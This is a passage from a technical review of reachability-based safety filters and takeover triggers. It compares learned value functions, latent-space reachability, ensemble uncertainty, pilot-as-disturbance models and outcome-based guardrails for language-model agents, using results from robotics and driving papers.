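*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in both reinforcement learning and DeepReach. In reinforcement learning, the value function and both players change at the same time, so each must keep adjusting to the others. DeepReach needs accurate gradients of the value function, which are hard to learn over long horizons or where the function has kinks.

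Their own method starts at the end of the time horizon, where the value is the distance to failure, and works backwards in short windows. Within each window, it tests the highest and lowest setting of each control and disturbance and compares the values of the resulting states. For the systems they consider, the best choice is nearly always one of these extremes. A policy network learns to imitate these choices, which replaces the contest between two learners with ordinary supervised learning. The method then freezes the finished window and uses it as the starting point for the window before.

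The three approaches were compared on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate without exceeding its speed limits. From most random starting states, failure is unavoidable because gravity soon makes the quadrotor fall too fast. DeepReachMPC builds on DeepReach, and ISAACS uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | States classified as safe | Starts from which its policy avoided failure | States certified afterwards |
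|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 2.06% | 0.63% | 0% |
| ISAACS | 67.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Feng and colleagues | 3.73% | 4.82% | 3.65% |

A trigger based on the ISAACS result would not have activated in two thirds of all states, although the ISAACS policy failed from every one that Feng and colleagues tested. They tuned the competing methods themselves, so the comparison may favor their own, but it does show how wrong a learned value function can be.

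### Which guarantee is lost, and what sampling restores

An exact value function guarantees that from every state with a positive value, some control avoids failure against every disturbance within the bound. A grid solver approximates this function, with an error that shrinks as the grid becomes finer. A neural network offers no such assurance, because it may be accurate at a million training states and still give a value that is too high or too low at the next one. A small average error isn't enough, because the trigger depends on the sign of the value, and even a small error can flip the sign near zero.

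Sampling restores a weaker guarantee. Engineers draw random states from the set that the network classifies as safe, simulate the learned policy from each one and count the failures. If too many fail, they raise the threshold so that only states with a larger margin count as safe, then test again. The certified column in the table above shows the states that remain once the test establishes, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that at most 1% of them lead to failure.

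The number of simulations required is small. If more than 1% of the states in a fixed set led to failure, the chance that *N* states chosen at random from it would all be safe would be less than 0.99ᴺ, which falls below 10⁻¹⁰ at *N* = 2,292. This calculation does not involve the number of state variables, so the same number of simulations would be enough for 3 variables or 80.

The restored guarantee is weaker in three ways. First, it allows some failures, and the 1% refers to states drawn at random. If the failing states lie together in a part of the road that the car uses every day, far more than 1% of journeys could be affected. Second, it covers only the simulated disturbances, which come from a learned opponent that may have missed the worst one. Third, it applies only to the learned policy, so to cover a human takeover, engineers would have to run the simulations with a model of the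 human.

With this weaker guarantee, learned value functions can handle far more state variables than a grid can. Feng and colleagues tested theirs on an artificial network with 80 variables, which they chose because the correct answer is known. The task was to reach a target, and the value function misclassified 2.1% of the states from which the target was out of reach. DeepReachMPC did about as well, while ISAACS misclassified 25.6%.

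They also trained a value function for a small racing car on 16,384-pixel overhead images of the track. In 50 simulated trials, a safety filter based on it prevented all collisions, including on tracks it had not been trained on, where the unfiltered controller crashed in 48% of trials. The number of pixels exaggerates the difficulty, because the images show a car with only a handful of state variables on a fixed track.

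### Reachability in a latent space

In all of these examples, someone could write down what counts as failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Nobody has convenient equations for that, so they learned each part of the reachability problem from data:

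1. A *world model* compresses camera images into a latent state, a vector of numbers, and predicts how an action will change it.
2. A *failure classifier*, trained on images labelled safe or failed, gives each latent state a positive or negative score. This score replaces the distance to the failure set.
3. Reinforcement learning solves the discounted Bellman equation entirely within the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more while it learns.

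In the simulations, the latent state had 544 numbers. A grid with only two points for each would have more than 10¹⁶³ values, so only a learned value function is feasible. The discounted equation keeps its form, except that it averages over the next latent states the world model predicts instead of using the worst disturbance. The latent version therefore no longer accounts for the worst case, even without learning error, although Nakamura and colleagues point out that a designer could use the worst of several predictions instead of the average.

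The first test used a simulated car with three state variables, for which computing on a grid gives the right answer. The learned monitor, working from images, missed 1.4% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms in 2.7% of the safe ones. A monitor that learned from the car's true state missed 5.0% and raised false alarms in 1.0%. Overall, using images reduced accuracy very little.

The second task was to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, after they had fallen. A takeover trigger needs this early warning. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

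The experiment with a real bag of sweets used a larger world model with a latent state of 256 × 384 numbers, trained on 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. It tested the filter on a robot policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

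Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. When they trained the simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the monitor classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car, which would cause false alarms. On the real robot, the filter made the opposite error and failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag that were stiffer than those in the training data, though it still worked with bags of a different colour. The stiffer bags moved differently but probably looked too similar to the training bags for the world model to distinguish them. UNISafe, a later extension, is designed to catch such cases by also treating high uncertainty in the world model as a failure.

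### Ensembles and the need for data

An ensemble takes little compute to run, regardless of the number of state variables. Five networks need five passes instead of one, and extra variables only make each network's input somewhat longer. However, more variables make it harder to collect enough data for disagreement among the networks to be a useful measure of uncertainty.

Suppose a designer divides the range of each variable into ten parts and wants at least one training example in every combination. This takes at least 1,000 examples for three variables and a million for six. With 1,000 examples, at least 99.9% of the combinations of six variables have no example.

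Learning from a few thousand demonstrations can work because real systems don't visit most combinations of state variables. A car rarely drives sideways at 100 km/h, for example. But a takeover trigger matters most in the states that demonstrations seldom reach, and these multiply with every added variable. In those states, the networks' disagreement can be too high or too low, and the designer has no data to check it. A grid has the same exponential problem, but the designer knows beforehand because the calculation won't fit in memory, whereas an ensemble with too little data runs as fast as one with enough, so the shortage is easier to miss.

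| Method | Largest example | Running cost | Data needed | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 4 variables, recomputed live | One lookup, or 16 ms to recompute a coarse grid | None beyond a model | Covers every disturbance within the bound, apart from grid error |
| Decomposed grid | 10 variables | A few lookups | None beyond a model | Same as the full grid, if the parts' controls can't conflict |
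| Set propagation, linear systems | 99 variables for the tube | 0.11 s to recompute with 4 variables, 70 s with 99 | None beyond a model | Covers every disturbance within the bound, with some false alarms |
| Learned value function | 80 variables | A few network passes | Simulated states | After sampling, at most 1% of certified states fail under the simulated disturbances |
| Latent-space reachability | 256 × 384 latent numbers | Encode the image, predict one step, evaluate | Recorded runs, including failures | No formal guarantee |
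| Ensemble | No fixed limit | One pass per network | Demonstrations that cover the situations it will meet | With a conformal threshold, a limit on false alarms in similar conditions, but none on missed dangers |

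## Which method raises false alarms, and which misses danger?

A reachability trigger fires when, according to its model, the controller may be unable to avoid a failure. An uncertainty trigger fires when the situation is unlike the training data. Because these conditions differ, the two triggers make different mistakes. They can also both be wrong at once, since a car can be in danger when neither condition holds and safe when both do.

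### Four cases

Suppose a car has both triggers. Its reachability model covers other vehicles, solid obstacles and the normal range of tire grip, and its ensemble of neural networks was trained on a year of driving in one city.

| Danger | Example | Reachability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model, familiar | Approaching a traffic queue too fast | Fires | Silent |
| In the model, unfamiliar | Approaching oddly shaped barriers too fast | Fires | Fires |
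| Not in the model, unfamiliar | Driving into a flooded underpass | Silent | Fires |
| Not in the model, familiar | Black ice on a daily route | Silent | Silent |

In the traffic queue, the reachability trigger fires however ordinary the scene is, because it depends only on the gap, the speed and the available braking. The networks were trained on thousands of queues, so they give similar outputs and the uncertainty trigger doesn't fire, even if all of those outputs are wrong. The barriers set off both triggers, provided the sensors register them as solid. The reachability model doesn't count flood water as an obstacle, so the safety value stays high as the car drives in, but the camera images are unlike the training data, so the networks' outputs differ and set off the uncertainty trigger.

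Black ice is the worst case because the model assumes normal grip and the road looks normal. Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated this in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on images from 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One of the filters they tested, UNISafe, combines both kinds of trigger by adding ensemble uncertainty to latent-space reachability. They call the ensemble "confidently wrong" because its uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside it and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

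The prediction error did rise as soon as the car entered the zone, when the latent state inferred from the camera moved away from the one the world model had predicted. Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the size of this error to estimate how far off the next prediction might be, and acts on the worst safety value within that distance. In this test it steered the car clear of the obstacle. But the error appears only once the model has begun to fail, so it can't warn a driver before the car reaches the ice.

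The two triggers also raise false alarms in different situations. Something harmless but unfamiliar, such as a carnival float parked at the roadside, can set off the uncertainty trigger. The reachability trigger can go off because a van in the next lane could swerve, even though it almost certainly won't.

Uncertainty can also be about something that doesn't affect safety. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compares failure detectors for an aircraft that taxis using a camera. One detector learned from labels generated by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Another, an ensemble, measured disagreement among five versions of the network that estimates the aircraft's state. The ensemble did not accurately predict which situations would end in failure, and its results depended heavily on the threshold. Labels based on the network's prediction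 error had a related problem, because a bad estimate doesn't always endanger the aircraft.

### Pilots as a disturbance

Reachability's false alarms come mainly from assuming worse disturbances than the road presents, assuming people behave worse than they do, and computing sets that are larger than the true ones. For example, assuming a wet patch can make a car brake early on a dry road.

People are harder to bound than wet patches, because they can physically do many things they almost certainly won't. Matni and Oishi (2008) ran into this problem in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, a study of landings in which the pilot and the autopilot both act on the aircraft.

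Their motivating case was the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. During a manual approach, the crew accidentally triggered an automatic go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. Unaware of this, they pushed the nose down. Their commands overrode the autopilot's at the elevators, but the autopilot kept moving the adjustable horizontal stabiliser towards nose-up. When the crew gave up on landing and pulled the nose up themselves, the elevators and stabiliser acted together, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

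The standard way to guarantee safety here is to treat the pilot's input as a disturbance, as though the pilot were trying to crash. Matni and Oishi rejected this because, in their earlier work on aborted landings, guaranteeing a safe go-around this way would have meant advising the aircraft never to land.

They instead ran the calculation under three assumptions about the pilot:

- A state is *safe* if the aircraft stays within its flight limits even when the pilot works against it, using up to a quarter of the full range of input.
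- It is *marginally safe* if the aircraft stays within its limits when the pilot does nothing.
- It is *recoverably safe* if the aircraft can stay within its limits when the pilot helps.

An example in *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* (Matni and Oishi, 2009) shows how much the assumption matters. An object must stay within 5 metres of a central point (the units are added here). It is 4 metres out and moving outwards at 3 m/s. The automation can decelerate it at 3 m/s², and a person can add or subtract up to 3 m/s².

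| The person | Net deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Distance available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps fully | 6 m/s² | 0.75 m | 1 m |
| Does nothing | 3 m/s² | 1.5 m | 1 m |
| Opposes with 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 4.5 m | 1 m |

This state is recoverably safe but not marginally safe. If the person could oppose with the full 3 m/s², the two inputs would cancel and nothing moving outwards could be stopped. Matni and Oishi note that treating the human as an unrestricted disturbance often leaves no safe states.

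These sets were meant to inform a cockpit display, but the boundary of the marginally safe set is also a natural basis for a takeover trigger. Beyond that boundary, the automation can't prevent failure without help, so the takeover request has to come before the boundary is reached, by at least the time a person needs to take over. The same calculation also identifies states in which a person must not interfere, which an ordinary takeover trigger doesn't account for. At Nagoya, the crew had control, but the aircraft's configuration had made their inputs dangerous.

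### Bounds that tighten with confidence

Fixing the pilot's authority at a quarter of the range is a guess that holds for every pilot and every moment. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, let the bound depend on how the person is behaving. Their robot car keeps playing the reachability game against the other driver, but removes moves that the driver is very unlikely to make:

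1. The robot models the other driver as either a leader, who expects the robot to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to the robot. A number β describes how closely the driver fits the model.
2. After watching the driver for a short time, the robot updates the probabilities of both roles and of three possible values of β.
3. It discards future trajectories that are very improbable under these beliefs. The extremes of acceleration and turning in the remaining trajectories become the new bounds.
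4. It looks up the backward reachable tube for those bounds.

If the driver's behaviour fits neither role, the low value of β becomes the most probable. All trajectories are then about equally likely, and the bounds widen again towards everything the car can physically do.

Tian and colleagues simulated 20 interactions for each combination of scene and driver. The override rate is how often the safety controller replaced the robot's plan.

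| Scene and simulated driver | Override rate, full bounds | Override rate, adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout, fits it roughly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway, fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway, fits it roughly | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway, ignores the robot | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No run ended in a collision with either method. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence check and let the robot trust its driver model even though the driver was ignoring the robot, 25% of the roundabout interactions ended in collisions. A version of the model that left out the robot's influence on the driver overrode the robot's plan almost as often as the full bounds did, because it misclassified cooperation as erratic behaviour.

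These results are good evidence that much of the conservatism is unnecessary, but weaker evidence of safety. Twenty interactions without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The worst-case guarantee also no longer holds, because a driver who yields for two seconds and then accelerates may make a move that the robot has just ruled out.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real cars. The adaptive tube was smaller than the full one and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. They then computed the smallest tube their approach allows, using the range of controls the human driver actually went on to use. Real drivers were less cautious than even that tube required. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to the game's assumption that the other driver will use that range in the most harmful way.

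### Real-time reachability on a small racing car

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) directly measured the effect of the model's bounds in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, using F1TENTH, a racing platform with one-tenth-scale cars. A main controller drives while a monitor computes the set of positions the car could reach over the next second if the current command continues. If that set touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a simpler fallback controller takes over.

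The monitor stores its sets as boxes, which are quick to compute but loose. This looseness can cause false alarms, so when the monitor finds an overlap, it keeps halving the time step and recomputing the set until the overlap disappears or the step becomes too small.

One of the main controllers was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned by imitation on a track without obstacles. In simulation, Musau and colleagues ran it five times in each of 12 settings, which differed in speed, obstacles and the number of other cars. With the monitor, the number of runs that included a collision fell from 41 of 60 to 12. For a controller that followed a fixed path, it fell from 34 to none.

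For a third controller, which steers towards the largest gap, collisions rose from 6 runs to 10, all 10 at the lowest speed. The fallback was a more cautious version of this controller, and Musau and colleagues had not verified it. They eliminated the remaining collisions by looking more than one second ahead, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

The runs in which the monitor did not switch controllers give a rough idea of how often it raises false alarms. At 1 m/s and with the larger number of cars, the monitor labelled about 35% of the gap-following controller's actions unsafe, yet the controller had no collisions in ten one-minute runs. This is partly because the monitor assumes the current command will continue for a full second, while the controller can correct it many times in that second. A time-to-react calculation, which looks for any remaining escape, would have raised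 the alarm later.

Musau and colleagues then added increasing percentages of uncertainty to the car's physical parameters, such as its motor constant, and recorded the share of time that the monitor let the vision network drive.

| Parameter uncertainty | Size of reachable set | Network drives, exact position known | Network drives, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 80% | 77% |
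| 15% | 10.6 | 76% | 65% |
| 30% | 24.1 | 45% | 42% |
| 45% | 47.7 | 38% | 2% |

The set sizes are for a car that knows its exact position. Up to about 15%, the extra caution has little downside. Beyond that, the sets start to fill the track, and with realistic position estimates the network hardly drives. A designer who widens the bounds to cover every possible surprise can therefore get a trigger that fires almost constantly.

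The monitor could still miss dangers such as a sudden swerve, because it assumed that other cars would keep their present speed and direction. This is nearly the opposite of assuming a worst-case driver, and it keeps the predicted sets small.

### When the representation merges safe and unsafe states

Reachability analysis in a latent space can also raise false alarms when the encoder gives nearly the same latent state to a safe scene and a dangerous one. Any trigger that uses this latent state must treat the two scenes alike. If nine safe scenes and one dangerous scene have the same latent state, the trigger can catch the dangerous one only by raising nine false alarms.

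Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested how much this matters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block appears at a random place. The block is visible in the camera image but cannot be inferred from the ball's position and speed. Each filter checks a planned action and either accepts it or brakes. They set the filters' thresholds by conformal prediction, calibrating on recorded dangers instead of recorded successes. This limits missed dangers, here to 2%, but does not limit false alarms.

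| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model's, trained with safety labels as well | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters missed about 2% of dangers overall, so the difference in refusals comes from the representation and the classifier trained on it. To check the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the world model's own latent state distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished them in 86%. The world model had learned to predict the ball's motion, but its latent state left out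 the block.

The middle column of the table matters to anyone relying on such a guarantee, because a filter can meet a 2% limit on average while missing 15% of one kind of danger if that kind is rare in the calibration data. The limit also applies to the random actions in that data and may not hold for the actions a planner proposes. So far the comparison covers one simulated maze and one world model.

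### How many alarms are real?

False-alarm rates that look small can still swamp a human supervisor, because most moments are safe. Suppose 1 moment in 1,000 is dangerous, and a trigger detects 95% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 moments:

- 100 are dangerous, and the trigger fires in 95 of them.
- 99,900 are safe, and the trigger fires in 4,995 of them.

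The trigger fires 5,090 times, and 95 of those alarms (about 1.9%) are real. Detecting every danger would raise this only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. In the maze, the best of the three filters has 98% detection and a 16% false-alarm rate. If dangers were equally rare there, about one in 165 of its alarms would be real.

An automatic fallback can live with such figures if each intervention is brief, but a person probably can't.

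Combining two triggers changes the arithmetic. Suppose both have the rates above and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangers detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Fire if either fires | 99.75% | 9.75% | 1.0% |
| Fire only if both fire | 90.25% | 0.25% | 26.5% |

Requiring both triggers to fire before a human takes over is less useful than it looks, because reachability and uncertainty do not make independent errors. Of the four dangers at the start of this section, this rule would catch only the oddly shaped barriers. It would miss the traffic queue and the flooded underpass, each of which one trigger catches alone. To cover those cases, a designer has to call for takeover when either trigger fires and find other ways to limit false alarms.

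### UNISafe: treating uncertainty as failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) takes this route to address a flaw in latent-space reachability. The safety value function learns from futures that a world model predicts, and in unfamiliar situations those predictions can be nonsense. In one of the paper's examples, the world model's training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place, so the value function learned to rate driving into the area as safe.

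UNISafe therefore counts two things as failure: a failure that the classifier recognises, and a prediction that is too uncertain. A small ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a bell curve instead of a single answer, and the uncertainty is

u = H(all the curves combined) − average of H(each curve)

where *H* is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and *u* is zero, because the spread is aleatoric. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the combined curve is much wider than any single one and *u* is large. This separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in the same way as splitting an ensemble's variance.

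The new distance to failure is

l_new = min{ l(z), κ·(ε − u) }

Here *l*(*z*) is the failure classifier's score for the latent state *z*, ε is the highest uncertainty that still counts as familiar, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The result is negative if either term is. Seo and colleagues use it in place of the ordinary distance in the discounted Bellman equation, so a state's value also reflects the states that can follow it. UNISafe can therefore intervene while the robot's predictions are still reliable, if the robot is heading for a state from which it can't avoid unreliable predictions. An ordinary uncertainty trigger would not activate until uncertainty was high.

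They set the uncertainty threshold ε by conformal prediction on held-out runs. Using each run's peak uncertainty made ε so high that many unfamiliar transitions passed as familiar, so they used a high percentile of each run's uncertainty instead.

The first task was steering a simulated car around a circular obstacle. The car had three state variables, few enough for a grid to give the exact answer. The training data contained 1,000 expert drives that stayed out of danger and only 50 random ones. Latent reachability alone classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. From 181 difficult but recoverable starting positions, latent reachability alone kept the car safe in 63% of runs, compared with 82% for UNISafe.

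Uncertainty makes up for missing examples of failure in the data, but adds little once those examples exist. With no random drives, reachability alone did no better than guessing (50% balanced accuracy), while UNISafe, which adds uncertainty estimates, reached 84%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

The filter was also sensitive to its threshold. In a version where the data contained no failures, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut balanced accuracy from 94% to 71%, because the filter then missed more than half of the unsafe states. In the obstacle task, Seo and colleagues also had to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area, using the car's true position. Otherwise the filter would have penalized the car for avoiding the obstacle by driving off the map, which was safe but unfamiliar.

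The second task, block plucking, allows the most direct comparison of the two families of methods. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran the same task policy from 1,000 starting positions with different filters.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
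| Reachability alone | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Reachability and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| Reachability and epistemic uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

Reachability alone intervened rarely and let most of the failures through. Adding total uncertainty, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, gave the lowest failure rate. But the filter replaced half of the policy's actions, and the arm completed the task less often than with no filter. Using only epistemic uncertainty raised the failure rate by two percentage points and cut the unfinished runs from 28% to 8%. This is good evidence that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters in practice, although the intervention rate was still high at 37.7%. The figures don't show how many of those interventions were needless.

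In a harder version, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. The policy failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with reachability alone and 22% with UNISafe. Reachability in a learned model barely helped once the blocks behaved in unfamiliar ways, as expected from the four cases.

In the third task, a real robot arm pulled a block from a Jenga tower and placed it on top. The training data was 720 runs, including 90 failures. Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time with a filter active. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with reachability alone, even though they had given it a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair. It fell in 8% with UNISafe, which replaced 19% of the commands. Because every replayed run was a failure, the test doesn't measure false alarms. Their evidence on false alarms is a demonstration in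 which a person steering the arm could still tilt and move the blocks carefully without interference.

### What UNISafe guarantees, and when it calls a human

Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit how often their detector of unfamiliar transitions flags familiar ones. They acknowledge that this does not limit how often the whole system fails, which also depends on the world model, the failure classifier and a value function learned by trial and error. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. They also warn that the model can predict a transition badly even when the detector counts it as familiar.

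In these experiments, when UNISafe rejected an action, a learned safety policy automatically chose another one within the same time step, so the results don't include takeover time or human mistakes. If a person had to handle every intervention in the block task, they would have to respond in more than a third of all steps.

An appendix describes a rule that is closer to a takeover trigger. If the task policy's action is unsafe and the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts, and Seo and colleagues say it should then request human intervention. In a demonstration with the Jenga tower, changing the colour of the target block did not cause a halt, but a much larger change in the scene did. This rule would spare the human most of the alarms, because the automation handles every case it can predict. It suits a robot arm that can stop and wait, but a car on a motorway would need to request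 a takeover while its fallback was still reliable.

Cao and Bansal later confirmed both the strength and the weakness of UNISafe in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its camera images. Under these conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because its uncertainty repeatedly crossed the threshold. Their own filter, which relies on observed prediction error, completed the task more often.

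In a second experiment, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the researchers replayed failed runs. UNISafe rescued many of the runs in which the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, an action unlike those in its training data. When the camera images were out of date but looked normal, UNISafe's uncertainty stayed low. In those runs, the best existing filter rescued only half as many as Cao and Bansal's filter.

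*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and adds an opponent, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The opponent is a network that shifts each predicted next state within a plausible range, so the safety policy must handle wrong predictions as well as uncertain ones. The designer again has to choose the size of that range, which involves the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms as any disturbance bound.

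## Can reachability be learned for language agents?

A language agent is a language model that acts in steps by issuing commands, tool calls or advice. To compute when such an agent should hand over control, a designer needs a state, control inputs, dynamics and a failure set, just as for the braking car. Some language agents have all four, but most lack at least one.

### When a language model steers a machine

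The easy case is a language model that steers a car or a robot, because the equations of motion are the machine's. A safety layer can treat the language model as an unreliable planner and check each proposal against the machine's reachable set, without any information about how the model produced it.

At each decision in *SanDRA*, software describes the traffic in words, and a language model ranks three combinations of actions, such as slowing down while staying in lane. The software turns each combination into a logical formula and computes the set of states the car could reach while satisfying the formula without hitting anything. If that set becomes empty within the planning horizon, the car can't carry out the combination safely, and the software tries the next one.

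When told to "drive faster" in one German city scene, GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first. The reachable set for that choice was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the vehicle ahead could block all the remaining space. The second choice also failed, but the third, slowing down in the current lane, passed. If no choice passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

The researchers compared this with DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check, in 30 simulated motorway runs per setting. The table shows the share of runs without a collision.

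| Driver | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| SanDRA, one predicted path per vehicle | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| SanDRA, sets of possible movements | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reachable sets provide the protection, since checking against a single predicted path still allowed collisions. In lighter traffic, the average distance travelled with the check was only slightly shorter, at 113.6 metres against DiLu's 116.5. When the check also enforced traffic rules such as safe following distances, the average fell to 85.6 metres and the car spent about a quarter of its time in fail-safe braking.

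A check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o's whole decision took 5.56 seconds. Checking all 12 possible combinations was still faster than waiting for GPT-4o. The model therefore contributes preferences about how to drive, and the car would be just as safe without it.

Reachability analysis doesn't require known equations of motion. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) recorded 600 steps of a robot moving in an empty space and computed its reachable sets, as zonotopes, directly from those data. They enlarged each set to allow for noise and for how much the robot's response could vary between recorded points. GPT-4o then planned a few steps at a time. If the sets for a plan touched an obstacle, the software adjusted the plan. If that failed, the robot fell back on its last safe plan, which ended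 in a stop.

A simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, had no collisions in any of the reported conditions. A filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep the robot half a metre from obstacles instead of 10 centimetres, and it still allowed some collisions. A physical model car reached its target without hitting the boxes in its way. Hafez and colleagues prove that their robot stays safe if the noise is bounded, the recorded data cover the robot's behaviour well enough, and every obstacle is stationary and immediately visible, so the proof doesn't cover a person walking past.

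### State, control and failure without a machine

For an agent that works on websites or talks to people, the reachable set has to describe something other than a moving body. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, write the general case in the same form as a control problem:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ξ_t)

The state *s* includes the conversation so far, the model's internal representations and the condition of any tools it uses. The action *a* may be a single token (a word or part of a word), a tool call or a whole plan. The disturbance ξ covers whatever users and outside systems do. An action is admissible if the next state is safe for every disturbance in the allowed range. Ramnauth and colleagues stress that a classifier of bad states only detects violations, and that preventing them requires a rule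 restricting the agent to admissible actions.

| | Braking car | Shopping agent | Model writing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Web page, cart, clicks left | Everything written so far |
| Control | Braking | Which link to click | The next token, or a change to the hidden state |
| Dynamics | Laws of motion | How the website responds | The language model itself |
| Disturbance | Wet patch | Price changes, missing stock | The user's next message |
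| Failure set | Hitting the obstacle | Over budget at checkout | Harmful text |

The shopping agent's failure set is exact, because subtracting the total from the budget shows whether the agent has overspent. But the designer has no equations for the website and no bound on what it might do. For a model writing text, the designer has the full dynamics, since the network can be run, but the failure set is not clearly defined.

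*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever tokens follow, just as a robot that has hit an obstacle has failed whatever it does next. But it relies on an oracle, such as a specially trained model or human moderators, to decide what is harmful. Any guarantee therefore covers the oracle's verdicts, which may differ from actual harm.

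The disturbance is a problem for both kinds of agent because a worst-case user can type anything. A strict reachability game would therefore probably leave no safe states, as happened when Matni and Oishi treated a pilot as an unrestricted disturbance.

### Learning a safety value from text

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) handles the missing dynamics by learning from simulated outcomes. Its guardrail, ReGuard, measures failure by the results of the agent's actions instead of by the text it produces. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the cart total, and for a driving agent it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

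ReGuard uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to read a text description of the situation. Such a model normally scores every possible next token by how likely it is. Reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a form of the discounted Bellman equation, turns these scores into safety values. The same network then serves as both monitor and fallback. Most guardrails for language models can only refuse, which would not steer a car away from an obstacle. ReGuard lets the agent's proposed action proceed if its value is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

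A shopping cart example shows why the value has to account for future actions. Suppose the budget is $50, the cart holds items costing $30, $25, $20, $10, $5 and $5, and the agent can remove only two before checkout. Removing the two most expensive items brings the total from $95 to $40, so the value is +10. If the agent instead starts by removing a $5 item, the best it can then do is remove the $30 item and check out at $60. The first removal therefore lowers the value to −10, even though it brings the total closer to the budget.

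Pandya and colleagues tested this with a $50 budget, carts of up to ten items, and a limit of five removals. ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained Llama-3.2-1B did so for five. In one run, a larger Llama model made the mistake in the example, using up its removals while expensive items stayed in the cart. With only eight carts, each accounts for 12.5 percentage points, so the test shows little more than that a small model can learn the task.

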